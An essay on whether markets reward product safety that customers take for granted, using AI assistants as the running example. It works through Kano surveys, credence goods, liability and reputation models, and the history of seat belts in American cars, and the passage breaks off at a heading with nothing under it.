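# Whether markets reward AI safety that customers take for granted

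## What does it mean for customers to take safety for granted?

Product safety is the degree to which a product avoids harming people and their property. Customers can see a product's price and notice how fast it runs, but they may not think about its safety until something goes wrong. If buyers neither notice extra safety nor pay for it, a manufacturer that provides it bears the cost and gets nothing back. The same worry applies to companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI).

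An accounting firm might buy an AI assistant to read documents, draft letters and send emails for its staff. The assistant has access to the firm's files, which the firm expects to stay private. The firm gives the developer no special credit for keeping them private, but it may cancel its contract after a single leak. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of a leak at some expense. The market would reward that improvement if it led to a higher price, more sales or customers who stay longer. If developers can't expect such a reward, they may supply less safety than is worth its cost once harm to everyone is counted. Economists call this underprovision.

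### Whom the harm reaches

A leak from the accounting firm's files could hurt the employee using the assistant, the firm that chose and paid for it, and the firm's clients. It might expose a medical note the employee kept in a work folder, or one of the firm's confidential bids. Users and buyers often want different things in business sales, because the employee has to put up with an assistant that keeps asking for permission, while the firm bears most of the loss when a careless one sends the wrong attachment. The leak may also expose clients' tax records, which would be a third-party harm because the clients neither bought nor used the assistant.

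Some harm to third parties also hurts the buyer. If an accounting firm's AI assistant leaks a client's data and the client finds out, the client can leave the firm or sue it, so a firm that foresees this will want a safer assistant. But if a fraudster uses the same assistant to write convincing emails, the victim has no comparable leverage over anyone, and the fraudster, who is the customer, is satisfied with the product.

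### Three reasons why safety may earn nothing

Customers may assume that every AI assistant on the market is safe. If they believe that all assistants keep files private, for example, a developer that promises privacy tells them nothing new, and one that protects files better than its competitors wins no extra business. The safety floor is the level of safety below which customers would leave and above which they won't pay more. Developers already have a reason to reach this floor. They will go beyond it only if customers start to care about differences above it, or if a regulator, an insurer or a large buyer raises the floor.

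The problem is different when customers care about differences in safety but cannot observe them. They would pay for the safer assistant if they knew which one it was, but a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one. Careful developers can solve this by offering evidence that would be expensive for a careless developer to copy, such as an outside test or a warranty that would ruin a firm whose product often failed.

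When the harm falls on people other than the buyer, better evidence about safety is not enough to make the market reward it. A buyer who knows exactly how often an assistant helps fraudsters may still choose it because it is cheaper. Unless customers care enough about strangers to pay more to protect them, courts, taxes or regulations have to make the buyer or the developer bear the cost of the harm.

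It is easy to choose the wrong remedy. Publishing leak rates helps customers who want to compare assistants but can't. It does little for customers who consider all the rates good enough, and it gives the fraudster no reason to switch. The accounting firm could be in all three situations at once, since it may assume its assistant is safe, have no way to check, and let its clients bear part of the loss.

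### Kano's classification

Quality managers have a standard vocabulary for features that anger customers when missing but do not please them when present. It comes from Noriaki Kano, a Japanese professor of quality management. According to Turner's *An Interview with Professor Noriaki Kano*, Kano started from the psychologist Frederick Herzberg's theory of work, which separates the conditions that prevent discontent from those that motivate. Kano wondered whether a similar distinction applied to buyers, and whether safety, remote control and image quality were even comparable as kinds of quality. *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality* (Kano, Seraku and colleagues, 1984) replaced the usual single scale from bad to good with two dimensions, how well a product performs and how satisfied the customer is, and applied the scheme to consumers' views of television sets and table clocks.

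*Kano's Methods for Understanding Customer-defined Quality* (1993), a Center for Quality of Management guide based on the experience of companies that used the method, illustrates the categories with a car. Brakes are a must-be attribute, because poor ones make drivers unhappy but even excellent ones leave them no more than neutral. Fuel economy is a performance attribute (Kano's own term is "one-dimensional"), because satisfaction rises and falls with it. A radio antenna that retracts by itself is attractive, because drivers enjoy having one but don't mind if it is absent. Many drivers are indifferent to a cigarette lighter. A reverse attribute is one that customers would rather not have, and a safety feature can become one if, for instance, an assistant asks for confirmation before sending every email.

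The guide advises product planners to meet all the must-be requirements, keep up with the market leaders on performance attributes and add a few attractive ones. It describes further work on a must-be requirement that is already satisfactory as less productive than work on the other two kinds. For a developer whose customers regard safety as a must-be attribute, this amounts to advice to stop improving safety once customers find it satisfactory.

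### From answers to categories

Kano's questionnaire has two questions about each feature. For the assistant, they might be "If the assistant keeps your files private, how do you feel?" and "If the assistant does not keep your files private, how do you feel?" Respondents choose from the same five answers for both questions, and a table matches each pair of answers to a category.

| Answer if the feature is present | Absent: I like it | Absent: It must be that way | Absent: I am neutral | Absent: I can live with it | Absent: I dislike it |
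|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like it | Questionable | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive | Performance |
| It must be that way | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| I am neutral | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| I can live with it | Reverse | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent | Must-be |
| I dislike it | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Questionable |

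"Questionable" marks a pair of answers that contradict each other. Most people will presumably dislike the absence of a safety feature, which puts them in the last column. Their category then depends on one choice of words. They count as performance if they "like" having the feature and as must-be if they say that it "must be that way".

Suppose that 100 users answer the pair about private files, and that 10 come out as attractive, 20 as performance, 60 as must-be and 10 as indifferent. The simplest procedure is to take the largest group and call the feature a must-be attribute, but that throws away the other 40 people. Mike Timko, an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, proposed two coefficients that keep more of the information. With A, P, M and I for the numbers of attractive, performance, must-be and indifferent responses, they are:

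Satisfaction coefficient = (A + P) / (A + P + M + I) = (10 + 20) / 100 = 0.30

Dissatisfaction coefficient = −(P + M) / (A + P + M + I) = −(20 + 60) / 100 = −0.80

Having the feature pleases 30 users in 100, and lacking it displeases 80. Timko used the coefficients to score a product against its competitors. A product gains 0.30 if it alone has the feature, loses 0.80 if only the rival has it, and gains or loses nothing if both have it. On this scoring, once every assistant offers private files, the feature adds nothing to any developer's score, but a developer that dropped it would lose 0.80.

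The 30 users are still worth a seller's attention. They may be a distinct group, perhaps lawyers or doctors, and the Center for Quality of Management recommends looking for separate market segments when answers divide. But the coefficients are calculated from numbers of people, so 0.30 doesn't measure willingness to pay, the most a customer would give for a feature. The questions also treat privacy as something an assistant has or lacks, so the answers can't show whether anyone would value a fall in leaks from one in ten thousand tasks to one in a hundred thousand. The safety floor's location therefore remains unknown, and its effect on a firm's profit also depends on costs and prices.

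### How attributes move between categories

In 2001 Kano suggested that customers' response to a successful feature changes over time. They are indifferent to it at first, then delighted by it, then compare products on it, and finally expect it. A new technology may later make the feature irrelevant. For other features, customers' response stays the same throughout, and some features are popular only briefly. If safety features follow the main pattern, the first developer to offer one could be rewarded for a while, until customers came to expect it from every developer.

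The evidence for this path is mixed. In *Towards the fine-tuning of a predictive Kano model*, Borgianni and Rotini (2015) compared pairs of published surveys, some years apart, about the same kind of product. Their main comparisons covered 15 attributes of notebook computers, websites and bank branches. Seven had moved along the expected path, four had not moved, and four had moved in ways that none of Kano's patterns allows. For example, notebook buyers treated low weight as a must-be attribute in a survey published in 2004 and as a performance attribute in one published in 2010.

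Bank security, the closest thing in the set to a safety feature, was a must-be attribute in both an Indian survey from 2004 and an Iranian one from 2012. Its satisfaction coefficient dropped from 0.48 to 0.09, while its dissatisfaction coefficient hardly changed, from −0.96 to −0.99. We would expect this pattern if customers had stopped giving banks credit for security but would be as angry as ever to lose it. The evidence is weak, however, because the surveys covered different countries and only about a hundred customers each, and one asked about the safekeeping of documents while the other asked about security in using the bank's services. Borgianni and Rotini conclude that a proper test would have to question the same customers repeatedly.

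### How far to trust a Kano result

The method is popular, but few of its users have tested it. In *Kano Analysis*, a 2022 industry conference paper, Google researchers Chapman and Callegaro did so by asking 10,638 people about three features of a future phone. They chose one feature that should fall into each main category: a touch screen (must-be), a higher-resolution camera (performance) and wireless charging (attractive).

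The touch screen and the charging came out as expected, with 60% and 57% of respondents in the predicted category, but the camera did not. The largest group, at 31%, found the camera attractive, and only 23% treated it as a performance attribute. Chapman and Callegaro suspect that the categories blur for technology products because buyers expect each generation to be better and also find the improvement attractive. That objection applies to AI too, since its users have also come to expect rapid improvement.

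They also asked roughly 1,500 people the same question twice in one short survey. Of those who first answered "I like it", 91% gave the same answer again. Of those who first answered "I expect it", this survey's wording for "it must be that way", only 39% repeated their answer and 41% switched to "I like it". The correlation between first and second answers was 0.735, which is marginal by the usual standards for survey questions.

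This unreliability matters for safety because these two answers separate a must-be attribute from a performance attribute. In the example of 100 users, if all 60 in the must-be group had said that privacy "must be that way" and 40% of them switched to "I like it" when asked again, 24 people would move to the performance group. That group would then be the largest, with 44 people against 36 in the must-be group. The satisfaction coefficient would rise from 0.30 to 0.54, but the dissatisfaction coefficient would stay at −0.80 because it counts both groups. The switching rate may well be different for safety than for phone charging, but whatever the rate, switching between these answers changes only the satisfaction coefficient. A Kano survey is therefore better at showing that customers would resent a missing safety feature than at showing that they would not reward its presence.

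Other tests examined the theory behind the scoring. When respondents could tick several answers at once, "like" and "expect" were negatively correlated, although common scoring schemes treat them as adjacent points on one scale. Liking and disliking behaved as two separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one. A more basic difficulty is that respondents have to predict their feelings about a hypothetical product, and such predictions are hard to check.

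Sample size is a smaller problem for clear-cut features. Chapman and Callegaro drew a thousand random samples of various sizes from their data. With 12 respondents, all three features fell into their usual categories only 45% of the time, and it took 200 respondents to get above 80%. Nearly all of the instability came from the camera, on which respondents were divided. The touch screen, with its 60% majority, was classified as a must-be attribute in every sample of 50 or more.

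A Kano result can therefore still be useful if it comes from a few hundred people and reports the whole spread of answers instead of a single label. By Timko's formulas, the touch screen's coefficients are 0.26 and −0.83, close to those of the imaginary assistant. Kano's questionnaire can also classify features at the design stage, before a product exists. *A critical review of techniques for classifying quality attributes* (Mikulić and Prebežac, 2011) compared five approaches and found only one other that can. The same cautions apply to the Kano surveys that researchers have run among ChatGPT users.

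Even a perfect Kano survey would cover only the first of the three reasons. Respondents who imagine an assistant that leaks files also imagine that they know about the leak, but real customers often don't know. And nobody sends the survey to the accounting firm's clients.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify qualities by when, if ever, the buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can judge by inspection before the purchase, such as the cut of a coat, from experience qualities, which a buyer can judge only by using the product, such as the taste of a wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which the buyer has to take on trust.

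*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two uses of the term "credence good". In the first, customers do not know what they need, like a driver whose mechanic recommends a new engine, but they can tell afterwards whether the car runs. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, even after using the product. Organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna are the usual examples. The second meaning fits AI safety better. The accounting firm can look up the assistant's price before buying and learns within weeks how well the assistant drafts letters, but it may never learn whether a copy of a file went to an outsider.

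Safety can be close to a credence quality even when customers would notice a failure, because failures may be too rare for most customers to see one. If one assistant deletes a folder by mistake once in 10,000 tasks and another does so once in 100,000, the second is ten times safer. But among customers who give their assistant 500 tasks, about 95% of those using the first and 99.5% of those using the second will see no accident. Nearly all of them will have had the same experience, so they can't use it to tell which assistant is safer.

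Kano came to a similar view of safety later in his career. In *Advanced TQM for the New Era*, Kano (2015) classes safety and reliability as "future quality", which no one can confirm at the point of sale, so buyers can only trust or distrust the seller. He still regards confidence in a product's safety as an important factor in the choice of brand. His small surveys about replacing a car are hard to interpret on this point. Among 46 former students who preferred the features of a particular maker, 41 had no concern about safety or reliability. Kano describes a second group, staff at a Taiwanese technology company, as mostly unconcerned too, but his table lists 41 of 63 as concerned. Drivers without concerns may also either trust the maker completely or never have thought about safety or reliability.

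Markets have ways of coping with qualities that buyers cannot judge. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) mentions warranties, the physician's oath and the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which removes the temptation to prescribe for profit. A seller's wish for repeat business is a safeguard only if customers find out about the quality of what they bought. In experiments published by the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, a requirement of truthful advertising or labelling was enough to make sellers supply good quality, but the need to attract repeat purchases was not.

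Dulleck and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 936 people in markets for a service. Sellers knew whether a buyer needed the cheap version or the expensive one, but buyers did not, so sellers could supply the cheap one either way. The market worked little better when buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. When buyers could choose among several sellers, prices fell and trade increased, but sellers still often supplied too little. Liability, which required sellers to provide a service good enough for the buyer's problem, made a large difference. The experimenters enforced this duty perfectly by removing the option to supply too little, and no court enforces liability that well. Buyers in the experiment always found out whether the service had worked, whereas an accounting firm can't count on finding out about a silent leak.

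## When will a firm pay for safety that customers do not ask about?

Suppose a guard adds $25 to the cost of a chainsaw and saves its user an average of $100 in accident losses. Polinsky and Shavell use this example in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* to show how a market can make products safer without courts or regulators. Buyers who understand the risk will pay $25 more for a saw with the guard, so manufacturers will fit it. Polinsky and Shavell add that real buyers are less well informed, so market incentives generally produce too little safety.

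Daughety and Reinganum (2010) explain the reasoning behind such examples in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*. Buyers who expect to bear a loss subtract it from what they will pay. Someone who would pay $300 for a harmless saw would pay only $200 for one that costs its users an average of $100 in injuries. Leaving off the guard saves the maker $25 but lowers the price by $100. A monopolist therefore fits the guard because it can charge more, and a competitive firm fits it because it would otherwise lose its customers to a rival. Liability affects only legal costs in this example. If the maker had to compensate every victim, buyers would pay $300 for the unguarded saw, but the maker would pay an average of $100 per saw in compensation.

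This result assumes that buyers can see how careful the maker has been and know as much as the maker about the risk, and that harm rises in proportion to use. A later chapter, *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016), drops the last assumption, because in areas such as medicines and online privacy each further unit of use may be more harmful than the one before. Informed buyers then judge the product by the harm from the last unit, which is above the average, and the price of every unit falls accordingly. If harm grows with the square of use, revenue falls by twice the actual harm. For any given output, a firm that faces no liability then chooses more safety than is efficient, even though its buyers are perfectly informed.

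### The firm's condition and society's

Now suppose that buyers assume every saw is already safe. They pay $300 with or without the guard, so the maker that fits it spends $25 and cannot raise its price. Whether it fits the guard anyway depends on what an accident would cost it. A firm that cares only about profit will take a precaution if

v + p(dL + sH) ≥ c

Here c is the cost of the precaution for each product sold, p is the probability of harm that it removes, and H is the size of that harm in money. The extra price that customers will pay is v. The chance that customers trace a failure to the firm is d, and L is the reputation penalty, the future profit that the firm loses when they do. Finally, s is the share of the harm that the firm pays as liability, averaged over all victims, including those who never sue. Society's condition is simpler, because the precaution is worth taking whenever

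pH ≥ c

Suppose, as in the original example, that a guard costs $25 and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100,000 injury, preventing $100 of expected harm. Buyers pay nothing extra for it. They trace one failure in five to the maker, which then loses $60,000 in future profit. Without liability, fitting the guard is worth 0.001 × 0.2 × $60,000 = $12 to the maker, so it leaves the guard off, although the guard is worth four times its cost. If the maker also has to pay a fifth of the harm, liability adds 0.001 × 0.2 × $100,000 = $20. The total of $32 exceeds the guard's cost, so the maker fits it.

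| Situation | Extra price (v) | Reputation (pdL) | Liability (psH) | Total | Does the maker fit the $25 guard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers know the risk; no liability | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 | Yes |
| Buyers assume safety; no liability | $0 | $12 | $0 | $12 | No |
| Buyers assume safety; maker pays a fifth of the harm | $0 | $12 | $20 | $32 | Yes |
| As above, but people trace half as many failures | $0 | $6 | $10 | $16 | No |
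| Only bystanders suffer; maker pays a fifth of the harm | $0 | $0 | $20 | $20 | No |

Reputation is worth nothing in the first row because buyers who already know the risk learn nothing from an accident. If these buyers expected compensation for a fifth of their losses, they would pay only $80 more for the guard, but the maker would save $20 in damages, so the total would still be $100. When informed buyers bear all the harm themselves, the firm's condition is therefore the same as society's.

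The fourth row shows that reputation and liability are both weaker when victims cannot tell what caused an injury, because those victims neither warn other customers nor sue. If everyone who traced an injury to the maker recovered the full loss, s would equal d, and anything that hid the cause would reduce both. Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to react weakly when losses are small or rare, hard to trace to a product, delayed by many years, or concealed. A silent leak of an accounting firm's files fits several of these descriptions.

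In the last row, the guard protects only bystanders, whom buyers do not care about, so the extra price and the reputation penalty are both zero. Polinsky and Shavell's examples are fishermen harmed by an oil spill and homeowners injured by an explosion at a chemical factory. They consider the case for liability stronger here than for harm to customers, because market forces do not penalise the firm for harming bystanders. With these numbers, the maker would fit the guard only if it had to pay for at least a quarter of the harm.

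Reputation can also lead a firm to spend too much. The penalty L is the firm's lost profit, some of which its rivals gain, so L can exceed the harm from the failure. If customers traced every failure and each one cost the maker $200,000 in future business, the maker would pay up to $200 for a guard that prevents $100 of harm. A firm may therefore overspend on preventing obvious failures while neglecting hidden ones that do as much harm.

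### Why the extra price is zero above the safety floor

Suppose the safety floor for saws is 3 injuries per 1,000 users, so that buyers reject any saw known to be more dangerous and treat all others alike. A maker that reduces the risk from 4 in 1,000 to 3 gains every sale it would otherwise have lost. A second maker that reduces the risk from 3 to 2 gains nothing, although it prevents just as many injuries. In this example, v equals the full price of the saw for the step that reaches the floor and is zero for any step beyond it.

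The market may be working well even if v is zero. If a further $25 precaution would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a $100,000 injury, it would prevent 10 cents of expected harm, and customers would be right to refuse it. A safety floor leads to too little safety only if it is below the level at which more safety stops being worth its cost. Customers who assume that a product is safe have little reason to find out what that level is.

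How much customers will pay for a product depends on their beliefs about it, which may be wrong. Polinsky and Shavell note that a year's supply of bottled water from Costco cost over $400 in 2008, while the same amount of tap water cost $0.51. In one survey, 43% of respondents thought bottled water was safer than tap water, and only 3% thought the reverse. Polinsky and Shavell accept that these beliefs may be exaggerated. Their account of the aircraft maker Cirrus is a better example of customers rewarding real safety. Cirrus fitted its small planes with a parachute that lowers the whole aircraft to the ground if the pilot loses control. It became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes, in significant part because of the parachute. Buyers could see the parachute and had no reason to assume that other planes had one.

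### One price for many buyers

A firm may also leave out a precaution that its customers understand and value, because some value it much more than others. Suppose that 50 buyers value the guard at $100 and another 50 value it at $10. All of them would pay up to $200 for an unguarded saw, which costs a monopolist $100 to make, and the guard adds $25 to that cost. If the monopolist sells unguarded saws to everyone for $200, it earns $10,000. With the guard, it can charge $210 and keep every buyer, which earns $8,500, or charge $300 and sell only to the 50 who value the guard more, which earns $8,750. The monopolist therefore leaves the guard off, although the average buyer values it at $55, more than its $25 cost.

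The economist Michael Spence identified this problem in 1975. A single price has to suit the marginal buyer, the one closest to walking away, and it gives the firm no information about how much the other buyers value quality. A regulator who wanted to correct the mistake would need to know the average valuation, which sales figures do not reveal either. The firm may also supply more safety than the average buyer's valuation would justify, if the buyers closest to walking away care most about it.

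The saw maker can simply sell the guard separately for $100 to the 50 people who want it. Software firms also sell different versions of a product, but their costs are different. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) models a seller that pays to develop its best version and can then copy it or remove features for free. Since copies are free, the efficient outcome is to give everyone the best version, and to improve it until a further improvement costs as much as it is worth to all buyers together. The monopolist stops sooner, because it can raise the price of an improved best version only by what that version's least keen buyer will pay for the improvement. A ban on inferior versions reduces its investment further.

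Competition does not solve the problem in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model. Firms first commit to a level of quality and then compete on price, which drives the price of anything that two firms can supply down to zero. Only the firm with the best product earns anything, and only for its lead over the second best. As a result, more buyers get an undamaged version, but the best version is worse than a monopolist's would be. Dall'Ara and Sartori write about quality in general and assume that buyers can see it. Their cost structure fits safety work on an AI model that many customers share, since the developer pays for the work once and every copy benefits. If customers cannot see the improvement or do not value it, the developer's return is lower than in their model.

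### When buyers suspect every seller

So far buyers have either known the risk or assumed that there was none. They may instead know that some sellers are careless, but not which ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed this situation with used cars, where sellers know a car's faults and buyers do not. Good and bad cars must then sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, and buyers become willing to pay even less.

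In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. To put it in dollars, suppose that cars are worth from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, evenly spread, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody buys. If the price drops to $750, the average car on offer is worth $375 to its owner and about $560 to a buyer, so again nobody buys. No cars sell at any price, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Akerlof counts this lost trade among the costs of dishonesty, in addition to whatever cheated buyers lose.

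His explanation also applies to firms that choose how safe to make a new product. When buyers judge each product by the average, the return on good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group. If 100 makers sell equal numbers of identical-looking saws and one of them fits the guard, average losses fall by $1 a saw. Buyers who somehow learn the average will then pay $1 more for any saw on the market, so the careful maker spends $25 a saw to earn $1. If all 100 fitted the guard, buyers would value every saw $100 more highly, but no maker has a reason to go first.

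Daughety and Reinganum's 2010 survey gives the general result for precautions that neither buyers nor courts can observe. The price depends on the care buyers expect, so extra care earns nothing, and a firm that faces no liability takes as little care as it can. Buyers who understand this expect only the minimum and pay accordingly, but they cannot buy the safer product they would have preferred.

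Safety therefore earns a careful maker equally little from suspicious buyers and trusting ones, but the two groups affect sales differently. Suspicious buyers pay less or stay away, and the falling sales give the industry a reason to look for a remedy such as inspection or a guarantee. Trusting buyers keep paying $300 for unguarded saws and bear the losses themselves. Sales then stay healthy until enough accidents become known, so strong demand for a product is poor evidence that it is safe.

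### The price of a reputation

Firms that hope to sell to the same people again have a reason to keep promises that no court enforces. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this reason is strong enough to prevent cheating. They assumed that buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and avoids the firm from then on. Even then, a firm that sells at cost will cheat, because it makes no profit on honest sales and so loses nothing when its customers leave.

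Customers can keep a firm honest only if they pay it more than its costs. The firm then has a stream of future profit that it would lose by cheating, and Klein and Leffler compare this premium to "protection money". A simplified version of their argument shows how large it has to be. Let m be the premium on each saw, over and above the cost of the guard, and let r be the interest rate. For this calculation, let d stand for the chance, in each period, that customers discover that the maker has left the guard off. By leaving it off, the maker saves c now. With probability d it loses a premium of m in every later period, which is worth m/r today. Honesty pays if dm/r is at least c, or

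m ≥ rc/d

When a guard costs $25 and the interest rate is 10%, the premium has to be only $2.50 if customers are certain to discover the omission within the period. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the premium has to be $25, as much as the guard costs. The condition is the same whether a firm cheats once or plans to cheat until customers find out. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm also expands its output to profit from the high price, which this condition leaves out.

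Buyers will accept a premium of at most $75, because the guard saves them $100 and costs $25 to make. If the chance of discovery is below about 3.3% per period, the necessary premium is more than $75, and buyers do better with the cheaper unguarded saw. Klein and Leffler recognise that the price needed to guarantee quality can be more than the quality is worth. This limit matters for safety in particular because careful and careless products often look the same to individual customers for years.

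Large sellers need a smaller premium because they are more likely to be found out. A maker that sells 500 unguarded saws a year causes an accident every second year on average, and if people trace a fifth of accidents, the chance of discovery is roughly 10% a year. A maker that sells 25,000 can expect five traced accidents a year, so discovery is almost certain. The small maker needs a premium of about $26 and the large one about $2.50, if one traced accident is enough to convince customers that the maker left off the guard. Polinsky and Shavell also expect market forces to work better for widely sold products than for something like a local manufacturer's space heaters, though their reason is that journalists and regulators pay more attention to widely sold products.

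The premium is also the source of the reputation penalty in the firm's condition. At an interest rate of 10%, a penalty of $60,000 is equivalent to losing $6,000 in profit every year. If rivals have pushed a firm's price down to cost, it has no such profit to lose, so its L is zero however angry its customers become. But if honest firms earn a premium, other firms will want to enter the market. Klein and Leffler argue that these newcomers cannot win customers with lower prices, because buyers would conclude that they were cheating. Instead, they compete by spending on things that lose their value if the firm's name is ruined, such as shop fittings and advertising. Customers can then infer from heavy advertising that a firm has a lot to lose, even if the advertisements contain no facts about the product. In equilibrium the premium is only a normal return on this spending. Shapiro's *Premiums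 for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) likewise treats the premium as compensation for the cost of building a reputation.

*Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982) argues that reputation rewards quality only after a delay, so sellers that choose their quality once and for all choose lower quality than they would if buyers were fully informed. Klein and Leffler add that no price premium can keep a firm honest in a period that everyone knows is its last. Expected growth discourages cheating because the firm has more future profit to lose, but new customers who haven't heard about past cheating make it more tempting. A developer in a young market such as AI may face both effects, since most of the customers it hopes to win have yet to arrive and few of them will know its history.

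The greatest difficulty is that reputation rewards safety only when customers are suspicious. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers refuse a saw that is too cheap because they infer that it has no guard. Customers who take the guard for granted see the same saw as a bargain. They will not pay the premium that gives careful makers a reason to stay careful, and a maker that charges it will lose them to a cheaper rival.

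### Why careful firms do not simply tell customers

A safer firm could publish its accident record. In theory, this starts a chain reaction that reveals every firm's record, which economists call unraveling. Suppose four firms make saws that cause average losses of $20, $60, $100 and $140 per user. Buyers who cannot tell the saws apart subtract the average, $80, from what they will pay for any of them. The safest maker can raise its price by $60 if it proves its record. Buyers then know that the other three makers' saws cause average losses of $100, so the second-safest maker can gain $40 by proving its record too. The average for the last two is then $120, and the third maker can gain $20 the same way. Only the worst maker stays silent, and buyers can infer that its saws cause the $140 loss.

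Daughety and Reinganum trace this result to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, and explain why it can fail. Disclosure may be expensive. If it costs the equivalent of $30 a saw, the two safer makers still disclose, but the third does not, and buyers cannot tell it from the worst. Firms may also choose whether to learn about their own risks. If some makers have never tested their saws, a maker may be silent because it doesn't know the risks, not because its record is bad. A law that forces firms to publish what they know can then make matters worse, because it gives them a reason not to test.

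When proof of safety is impossible or too expensive, a high price can sometimes signal safety instead. Daughety and Reinganum describe a firm that faces no liability and makes a safe product at a higher unit cost than its careless rivals. If it sets its price high enough, the careless firms will not copy it, because they earn more on each sale and would lose more from selling less. Customers can therefore infer safety from the price, but fewer of them can afford the safe product. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless, a low price can signal safety instead. A safe firm expects to pay less in damages, so it can charge a price at which a careless firm with the same sales would lose money. Customers therefore need to know who pays for accidents before they can infer anything about safety from a price.

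Unraveling also depends on customers assuming the worst about makers that disclose nothing. If buyers assume that every saw is harmless, they won't pay less for a saw from one of these makers. If the safest maker disclosed its average loss of $20, buyers would learn that its saws injure people, and its price might fall. Unraveling therefore never starts, even if disclosure is free and perfectly credible.

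A rival may not want to correct the customers' mistake. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, 2006) explains why, using products with an extra cost that some customers overlook, such as the minibar in a hotel room. Suppose that a room costs a hotel $100 to provide and that the average guest spends $20 on an overpriced minibar, all of it profit. Competition pushes the price of the room down to $80. A rival that offers free drinks has to charge $100, so it advertises that other hotels' minibars are overpriced. But a guest who believes the advertisement can book the $80 room and bring drinks from home. The rival has then paid to educate customers who go elsewhere, and it would make more money by keeping quiet and running the same kind of minibar.

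This argument carries over to safety only in part. A hotel collects what its guests overspend, but a saw maker gains nothing from its customers' injuries beyond the $25 it saved by leaving off the guard. A buyer who understands the risk and has no other protection will pay for the guard, so a maker can profit by explaining the risk, at least until its competitors fit guards too. If they do so quickly, they share the benefit of a campaign they did not pay for. The hotel problem returns when customers can easily protect themselves. An AI developer that warned accountants about leaks might persuade some of them to buy its more secure assistant, but others might buy the cheapest assistant and keep their clients' tax records away from it.

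## Did car buyers refuse to pay for safety?

American car makers said little about accidents partly because their executives believed that "safety doesn't sell" and that raising the subject would spoil customers' enjoyment of cars in general. They based this belief mainly on two episodes, Nash's seat belts of 1949 and Ford's safety campaign of 1956. Ronan (1979) examined both in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, and concluded that safety had in fact been very marketable. His figures show that a sizeable minority of buyers would pay for safety features, but they can't show whether the Ford campaign won or lost sales.

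### The belts under the seat

In 1949 Nash installed seat belts in 40,000 cars. A year later, it found that owners had used only about 1,000 of them. Nash later became part of American Motors, whose president, George Romney, told Congress that customers wanted dealers to take the belts out.

Nash, however, had promoted the belts as an accessory to its reclining seats rather than as safety equipment, according to *The Influence of Ralph Nader's Book, Unsafe at Any Speed* (Gringhuis, 1969), a thesis on car advertising. One billboard showed a grandmotherly woman asleep with her belt on. When Nash dropped the belts in 1950, it said some owners had not known their cars had them, because the belts lay out of sight under the seat. Those owners had never decided whether a belt was worth having.

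Many people who did know about belts wrongly thought they were dangerous. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) reports that many drivers thought it better to be thrown out of a crashing car than to stay inside. Others feared that a belt would trap them in a fire or under water. In Kano's terms, belts were a reverse attribute for these drivers, who would have refused one even for free. In a study of road accidents published in December 1954, Cornell University researchers found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury. They also found that fires followed only 0.2% of accidents that caused injuries, and that cars ended up under water in only 0.3%.

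### What Ford offered in 1956

Ford had been doing its own crash research since 1951. It compared 81 cars with belts to 81 without, matching them by make, weight, speed and type of accident, and found about 60% less injury with belts. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, persuaded his colleagues to make safety a theme of the 1956 models. He argued that the government would step in if the industry did nothing.

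The package, which Ford called "Lifeguard Design", had five parts. Every car had stronger door latches, a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass, and a steering wheel with a recessed hub that gave way slowly when the driver hit it. Seat belts and padding for the instrument panel and sun visors were optional. Padding cost $16 and the two options together cost $25, so belts added $9. However, Ronan also mentions a price of about $30 for a pair of front belts with installation. Ford supplied both options at cost, so it could profit from them only by selling more cars.

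Ford was unsure whether customers wanted belts. Making five belts standard would have cost about $25 a car, or $37.5 million for the 1.5 million cars it expected to sell. That looks cheap by society's test. Ford estimated that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year. Weingroff, in *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, cites an official count of about 61 million vehicles, so that would be one life saved a year for every 3,050 vehicles. If a car lasts ten years, fitting belts to 305 cars would save one life for about $7,600. Ford's estimate was probably too high, since it assumed that people would wear the belts. If only one owner in 40 wore them, as with the Nash, the cost would be about $305,000 a life.

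To launch the new models, Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. A crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television. Dealers received brochures that compared crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets. Ford also offered its safety designs to any competitor, hoping the industry would start to compete on safety.

### What customers did

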